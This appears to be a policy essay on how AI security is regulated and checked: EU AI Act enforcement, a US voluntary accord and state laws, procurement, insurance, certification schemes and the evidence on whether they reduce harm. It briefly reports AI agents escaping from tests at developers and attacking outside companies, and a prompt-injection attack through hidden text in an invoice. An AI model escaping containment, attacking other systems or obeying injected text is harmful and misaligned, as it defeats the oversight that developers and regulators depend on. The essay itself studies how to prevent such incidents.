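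The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first formal questions on 24 August. He describes its earlier approach as very cooperative. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the questions on security went to about ten companies with the most advanced models.

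The Commission asked developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how they protect their buildings, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Companies must answer, and can be fined if they ignore repeated requests. According to Euractiv, the Commission can also evaluate models itself, order specific measures and, as a last resort, fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover. *EU-Kommission* (2026), published by etailment, reports that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases and is building its own secure test environments.

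In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had escaped from tests. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, so the effectiveness of a reporting duty depends on how well companies monitor their agents.

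On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

Any case may depend on whether the AI Act covers models that are still in testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Zhang Ying of Internet Law Review notes in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and argues that this may exclude a model that escapes during an internal test. Bloomberg's sources suggest getting round this by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during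 internal research.

If Zhang is right, the gap is serious, because the disclosed incidents happened during training or evaluation. The summer's events are still a poor test of whether compulsory rules work. The duties had applied for almost a year when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but nobody could yet fine a company for ignoring them.

Campaigners want the Commission to verify more of what companies claim. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three organisations, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell. They point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, such as how much computing power they used. A developer that understated this figure could put itself below the threshold for Article 55.

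### The United States

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and prevent them from hacking other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
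4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord creates no legal duties, so a company that dropped its auditor would risk only its reputation. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord also sets no common auditor or test method. Each company can therefore choose an auditor that applies a lenient test.

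The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* are mainly about what models might do. None of the accord's four layers mentions theft of weights, poisoned training data or prompt injection, so even full compliance might do little for the insurer. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

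The federal government had already tried a voluntary scheme that summer. A June order gave officials until 1 August to write a framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Semafor's *white house silent on public release of its ai framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta hadn't seen the details before a White House briefing, and that officials wouldn't say whether they would publish the framework. A company that wasn't invited might have had to decide whether to join without reading the terms, whereas companies can read a law, even a badly drafted one.

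States have gone further. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering, and to report serious incidents. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. California also plans a registry of AI auditors.

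Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028. Zhang notes that the state's law expressly covers development, so it may apply to models that the EU's definition leaves out. But she finds that the main disclosure duties in the state laws begin when a company deploys a model. Before deployment, they regulate models less directly, through risk assessments of internal use and the annual audits.

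A federal law might override these state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits against it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

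The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its original text would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, published a summary of a revised version that would keep any state law more protective than the bill. She hadn't yet released the full text.

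Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, which made federal rules more likely, though far from certain. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for making the developers of the most advanced models adopt a risk framework, but expects divided government to complicate any bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may move faster. The insurer's small provider will see little immediate effect, since the American proposals target companies thousands of times its size.

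### How a voluntary code for devices became law

The UK has kept its AI security code voluntary, as it first did with its code for connected devices such as doorbells and baby monitors. It published the device code in October 2018, and ETSI turned it into a technical specification in 2019 and a European standard, EN 303 645, in 2020. The government later decided that too few manufacturers were following the code, and binding rules took effect in April 2024.

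Australia followed with compulsory rules for smart devices on 4 March 2026. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* reports that these rules are based on EN 303 645. Several Australian government bodies belong to ETSI, and the country often adopts or adapts ETSI's standards. Like EN 303 645, ETSI's AI baseline began as a British code, so it could plausibly become law by the same route.

The device standard EN 303 645 has 13 main groups of provisions, but the British and Australian governments made only three of its requirements compulsory. Manufacturers can't give every device the same default password, they must tell people how to report a security flaw, and they must state how long they will supply updates. An official can check all three quickly without knowing how the device works.

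A few requirements in ETSI's AI baseline are just as easy to check. Developers must publish hashes for the model components they release, and companies must publish a policy for receiving reports of flaws. A government could make these mandatory now with little risk of the rules going out of date, but they would not stop an attack like the hidden text in the invoice. The requirement that AI systems "withstand" attacks is more relevant, but it would make a bad law because it has no pass mark.

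The device rules are also written for products that one manufacturer makes and a shop sells. Officials can take an insecure doorbell off the shelves. They would have more trouble with the claims assistant, because its parts come from several suppliers, some perhaps in other countries, and the provider may change it every week.

Turning the code for devices into law was also slow, taking the UK about five and a half years. If the AI code of January 2025 took as long, binding rules would arrive in mid-2030. The delay gave officials time to learn which provisions manufacturers could follow, but millions of people bought insecure devices in the meantime.

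### Procurement, contracts and insurance

Governments and companies can apply pressure without a general law on AI security. A large buyer, for instance, can refuse to buy an insecure product. The US Department of Defense does this with ordinary computer security through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. Since November 2025, it has been adding the certification to new contracts, so only companies that want the work have to show that they meet the required level.

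Procurement works best when the government is a large customer and the supplier sells everyone the same product. If a model developer improves its security to win a defence contract, an insurer that uses the same model may get a safer product too. The original FRONTIER Act would have left states free to set their own terms for what they buy, so states could still require security practices in their contracts even if Congress overrode their other rules. Procurement has little influence on a provider that sells only to private insurers.

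Contracts can turn a voluntary standard into a duty between two companies. For example, Visa, Mastercard and other card companies created a common security standard, PCI DSS, which shops must follow under the contracts that let them accept cards. A shop that breaks the rules can face financial penalties or lose the ability to take cards, even where no statute mentions the standard.

The card companies can do this because shops can't easily manage without them. The insurer has some of the same power over its six-person provider, but the provider has almost none over the developer of a leading model. The patient whose letter leaks isn't a party to any of these contracts, so the contracts protect her only if the insurer cares enough about the leak to enforce them.

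**Cyber insurers** can ask about particular safeguards and charge more, or refuse cover, if they are missing. In 2022, the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the manufacturer had claimed to use multifactor authentication more widely than it did, and the two companies agreed to cancel the policy.

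An equivalent question for AI might be whether an agent can send email without approval. The underwriter can check the answer without understanding the model. Setting the price is harder, because insurers have decades of records on fires but few on prompt injection. One flaw in a popular model could also affect thousands of policyholders on the same day. Insurers might respond by excluding AI losses altogether, which would leave the provider to cover them without advice on how to prevent them.

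All three levers work better for products like the claims assistant than for frontier models. A buyer can see and limit which tools an assistant uses, but it can't inspect the systems where a developer stores its model weights, and the losses from a stolen or sabotaged model could exceed anything an insurer would cover. That seems to me a good reason to apply compulsory rules first to the largest developers, and to start with duties that an outsider can check, such as reporting incidents and answering a regulator's questions. For the six-person provider, contract terms on permissions would probably do more good than a general duty to be secure.

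### Comparing countries with and without a law

Comparing countries by their number of reported incidents would be misleading. If EU companies have to report incidents and others don't, the EU will appear to have more of them even if its systems are safer. Researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on what companies choose to disclose.

Researchers could estimate the law's effect by comparing tools that set health insurance prices in the EU and the UK. The Act lists these tools as high-risk, so Article 15 will apply to them in the EU from December 2027, while the UK has no such rule. One team could attack a sample from both places before and after that date and record how long each tool withstands the attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average rises from 10 hours to 30 in the EU and from 10 to 18 in the UK. The UK's 8-hour gain suggests that security was improving anyway,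 so the law would account for about 12 of the EU's 20 extra hours.

The researchers would have to choose providers that sell in only one of the two places, since a company that sells in both may improve its product everywhere. They would also need to include new products, because the Act mostly doesn't apply to systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. Tools that price motor insurance, which Annex III doesn't list, would be a useful check. If they improved as much in the EU as the listed tools did, either the law had influenced products outside its scope or something else had caused the change.

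This method wouldn't work for frontier models, because there are few developers and each sells much the same model worldwide. But a single incident can affect organisations in several countries with different reporting laws. Researchers could compare how many days the developer took to notify each government, starting with the 84 days OpenAI took in Australia. That comparison could begin now, whereas the first round of attack tests on insurance tools must take place before 2 December 2027.

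## How compliance is checked and whether it reduces harm

When a law or a customer's contract requires a security practice, somebody has to check whether the provider follows it. The check usually produces a document, such as a completed questionnaire, an audit report or a certificate. Supporters of certification argue that earning a certificate makes a company look at things it would otherwise ignore. One medium-sized business interviewed for DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) said that getting certified had helped it find security gaps. Critics reply that a company can write good paperwork about an insecure product, and that its customers then stop asking questions. How useful the document is depends largely on what the checker examined.

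### Four kinds of check

The cheapest check is a self-declaration. The six-person provider reads ETSI's standard, decides that the claims assistant meets it and announces this on its website. According to Wired-Gov, ETSI was still developing TS 104 216, its specification on how to assess conformity, in January 2026. Without a shared method, each company decides how thoroughly to test.

The customer or an industry body chooses the questions in a questionnaire. In the Cloud Security Alliance's version, the AI-CAIQ, a provider explains how it implements the controls in the AI Controls Matrix. At Level 1 of STAR for AI, the Alliance's certification scheme, the provider posts its answers in a public registry without an outside audit (Cloud Security Alliance, *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*). The insurer can read them before it buys, and the provider can give every customer the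 same answers.

A program called Valid-AI-ted grades the answers of companies that want an extra badge. When the Cloud Security Alliance introduced the program for cloud companies, it let members resubmit as often as they liked and other companies up to ten times. Applicants privately receive a score for each question, so they know which answers to improve. The program grades only the answers, so a company might just write a better one instead of fixing its product.

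In an outside audit, someone from another organisation examines records, interviews staff and may inspect the system. Certification adds published criteria and a certificate. The main certificate for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, covers a company's management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and reviews it uses to manage its AI. Such certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year, but the provider may change the claims assistant every week. The Cloud Security Alliance describes ISO/IEC 42001 as showing that "the management system exists" and offers its own controls to supplement it.

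That addition is Level 2 of STAR for AI, which the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched on 20 November 2025 with Microsoft and Zendesk as the first holders. *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* lists the first version's requirements as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed AI-CAIQ and a Valid-AI-ted score. Accredited auditors had examined the management system, but the company supplied the answers about AI security and a program graded them. The Alliance now describes Level 2 as an independent assessment that also covers the AI controls. Companies can also qualify through ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security, without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Buyers shown a Level 2 badge should ask when the company earned it and by which route.

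### From a requirement to the evidence

For the claims assistant, the most important requirement in ETSI's standard is probably provision 5.1.2-6, which limits the assistant's permissions and requires a risk assessment of them.

An assessor would first ask the provider for a list of every account and key the assistant uses, with a reason for each permission, and then for the risk assessment. Because the provider could have written both documents the day before, she would also ask the insurer's database administrator for a printout of the assistant's actual permissions. The printout could show, for example, that the assistant has access to all claims, although the list says it can access only one at a time, because an engineer widened the permission and forgot to change it back.

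Finally, she would use the assistant's key to try to open a claim file the assistant doesn't need. If the file opens, the provider fails, even if its documents are good.

| Check | Likely evidence on permissions | What it leaves unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A statement that the assistant meets the provision | Everything behind the statement |
| Questionnaire | A written account of how the provider limits access | The actual settings |
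| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A procedure for approving permissions, with records that staff follow it | The assistant's own settings, unless the auditors happen to sample them |
| STAR for AI Level 2, current version | Evidence of access controls that an outside assessor has reviewed | Changes since the assessment, and attacks nobody tried |
| Hands-on test | The result of trying to open the wrong file | Changes since the test |

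Even the hands-on test covers only one day. The provider could write a short program that compares the list with the actual permissions every night and saves the result. The assessor could then review a full year of results, with little extra work for either party.

### How many organisations check

The best official figures come from the UK, where DSIT surveyed a random sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. It found that 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools and another 10% were adopting them or actively considering it. Interviewers asked organisations in either group whether they had "specific cyber security practices or processes in place" to manage the risks of using AI. Among these businesses, 24% said yes, 38% said they might add some within a year, and 31% had no plans to. Among the charities asked, 27% said yes.

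About 7% of all the businesses therefore reported any security practices for AI. The share among businesses already using AI may be higher than 24%, since that figure also covers some that hadn't started and had nothing to secure yet. But a business could also have answered "yes" for as little as a memo telling staff not to paste customer data into a chatbot.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports a survey that asked whether organisations had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them", which DSIT did not ask businesses. In the survey, 64% had such a process, up from 37% a year earlier; 40% repeated the assessment periodically and 24% did it only once.

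These results look much better than DSIT's, mostly because different people answered. The World Economic Forum surveyed 804 executives, academics, public-sector security leaders and others around the world, while DSIT's sample represents British employers, 81% of which have fewer than ten staff. The insurer probably resembles the World Economic Forum's respondents, and its provider DSIT's. Some of the year-on-year rise may also come from a change in who took part, because the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) had only 321 qualified participants and the later survey drew on many more countries.

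A check also has to influence a decision. An employee of a medium-sized wholesaler or retailer told DSIT's interviewers that the company had adopted a new customer database even after the employee pointed out that it didn't support multifactor authentication. Only 22% of businesses in the survey considered security "to a large extent" when they bought software, and 15% had formally reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers.

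Audits can also overlook the product itself. DSIT asked the 18% of businesses that had audited their vulnerabilities what the audits included, but offered only three choices: whether the company had a security strategy, whether security was part of its governance, and whether all board members took part in security discussions. The answers therefore don't show how many auditors tested whether they could open restricted files.

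### Scoring developers' safety frameworks

Companies that train the most capable models publish frameworks describing how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They took the criteria from a proposal, led by one of the paper's authors, to apply risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. They published each company's score on each criterion with their reasoning and quotations from the framework, so readers can check how they reached it.

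Anthropic had the highest total score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best existing practice from the 12 frameworks for each criterion.

The median score for risk treatment, which includes protecting model weights from theft and safeguarding against misuse, was 21%. Copying the best practices would raise it to 54%. The frameworks were weaker on oversight of the company's work. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

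Low scores don't necessarily mean poor security. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they accept that a company's practice may differ from its published text. A developer might keep its best defences secret to avoid helping spies, which would lower its score. Another might promise strict access controls while its engineers keep copies of the weights on their laptops.

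The wording of companies' frameworks often makes it hard to tell whether they have kept their commitments. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. A company that promised only to consider a pause could comply by considering it briefly and then continuing development. Some companies also weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

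Under California's SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so the framework's wording matters more. Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine also gives developers a reason to publish weaker plans, so a regulator can't infer how secure a company is from how firm its promises are.

### Whether the practices prevent harm

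Investigators can often identify the measure that was missing in a particular incident. In 2026, for example, Anthropic's test machines had a live internet connection that nobody had checked, and without it the agents couldn't have reached outside companies. This is good evidence about that incident but much weaker evidence about certificates or ratings. Anthropic had the highest framework score and held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which the Cloud Security Alliance had listed in the registry by late 2025. But one company's experience can't show that certificates are useless, since a less careful developer might never have noticed its incidents.

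Researchers can't tell from incidents alone, however many they collect, whether security practices reduce harm. They also need to study organisations that had no incidents. Of the British businesses using or considering AI, 69% told DSIT that they had no security practices for AI. If investigators found the same percentage among businesses harmed through their AI tools, the harmed businesses would be no more likely than the rest to lack such practices.

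Simple comparisons can even make security look harmful, as DSIT's figures for very small and large businesses show.

| Share of businesses | Fewer than 10 staff | 250 or more staff |
|---|---|---|
| Require two-factor authentication | 43% | 90% |
| Trained staff in cyber security in the past year | 14% | 84% |
| Reviewed their immediate suppliers' risks | 12% | 48% |
| Noticed a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 69% |

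Large businesses take more precautions but also report more attacks, because they are more attractive targets and have more people and tools to notice an attack. DSIT counts a fraudulent email as an attack even if the employee ignored it. Training can't stop that email from arriving, so a study of whether training works should count outcomes such as stolen money or leaked records. Among businesses that noticed a breach or attack, 19% suffered at least one such outcome.

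The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, which certifies ordinary computer security, is a useful comparison. It covers firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection, and software updates. A stricter version, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds an outside technical assessment. Between the last two surveys, the share of businesses with the basic certificate rose from 3% to 5%, while the share reporting a breach or attack stayed at 43%. A two-point rise in certification could hardly change the national figure, so these results don't show that the scheme failed.

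Insurers' pricing is weak evidence that certified organisations are safer. One charity told DSIT's interviewers that insurance would be "prohibitively expensive" without Cyber Essentials. An insurer that charges certified organisations less presumably expects fewer claims from them, since it would otherwise lose money on the discount. But the same charity described the certificate as a sign of taking security seriously. If careful organisations are more likely to seek certification, the discount can be profitable even if certification itself prevents no attacks.

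Another problem with comparing certified and uncertified businesses is that some uncertified ones also have the controls. DSIT found that 24% of businesses reported having controls in all five areas, while only 5% had a certificate. If all the certified businesses have the controls, so do about a fifth of the uncertified ones. A study that found little difference between the two groups might therefore show only that the certificate adds little, even if the controls work well.

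Even strong evidence that Cyber Essentials works would apply only partly to AI. User access is the most relevant of its five areas to prompt injection, but only if the assessor checks the assistant's account as well as people's accounts.

The evidence is better for some technical controls, because researchers can switch them on and off while keeping everything else the same, as Costa and colleagues did with FIDES. Such experiments show a causal effect, though only for the attacks in the benchmark. No comparable experiment has tested whether requiring a certificate makes companies use such controls and keep them switched on.

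### The records that are missing

The most useful data would be incident reports in a common format, each linked to the controls in place at the time of the incident. A report on the claims assistant would record its permissions, whether a clerk had to approve emails, which model it used, when someone last tested it and what harm followed. Researchers would also need the same details for similar products that had no incident.

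In the study by Gekker and colleagues, better sharing of information and incidents ranked second with experts for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. But voluntary reporting would leave large gaps. Among British businesses that noticed a breach or attack, only 40% reported the most disruptive one to anyone outside the company.

DSIT already collects some of the necessary information by surveying the same businesses about both AI security practices and attacks. But the survey's list of attacks has no category for attacks on AI systems. If hidden text made an AI assistant leak customer records, the business would probably choose "unauthorised accessing of files" or "any other types", and researchers couldn't distinguish the incident from one involving a stolen password. Adding this category to next year's questionnaire would help, although there might be too few cases at first to compare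 businesses with and without the practices.

Researchers could study fewer products by starting with those that have had an incident and comparing them with those that haven't. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 50% of products without an incident prevent their agents from emailing strangers, compared with 30% of products with one. A study with about 93 products in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Following products until some suffer a breach would require thousands of products.

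Such a study would still find only a correlation, since a provider that restricts email probably takes other precautions too. Customers' demands for certification might help researchers separate the effect of a security requirement from that of a company's general caution. The share of large British businesses that require suppliers to hold some security certificate rose from 21% to 41% in a year, and one small company told DSIT it was looking into Cyber Essentials "purely because clients are asking for it". Researchers could compare suppliers like this one with similar suppliers whose customers made no such demand, before and after the demand. They would have to check that the customers hadn't imposed other security measures at the same time. If harmful incidents fell only among the suppliers that had to get certified, researchers could no longer explain the difference just by saying that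 careful companies seek certificates.
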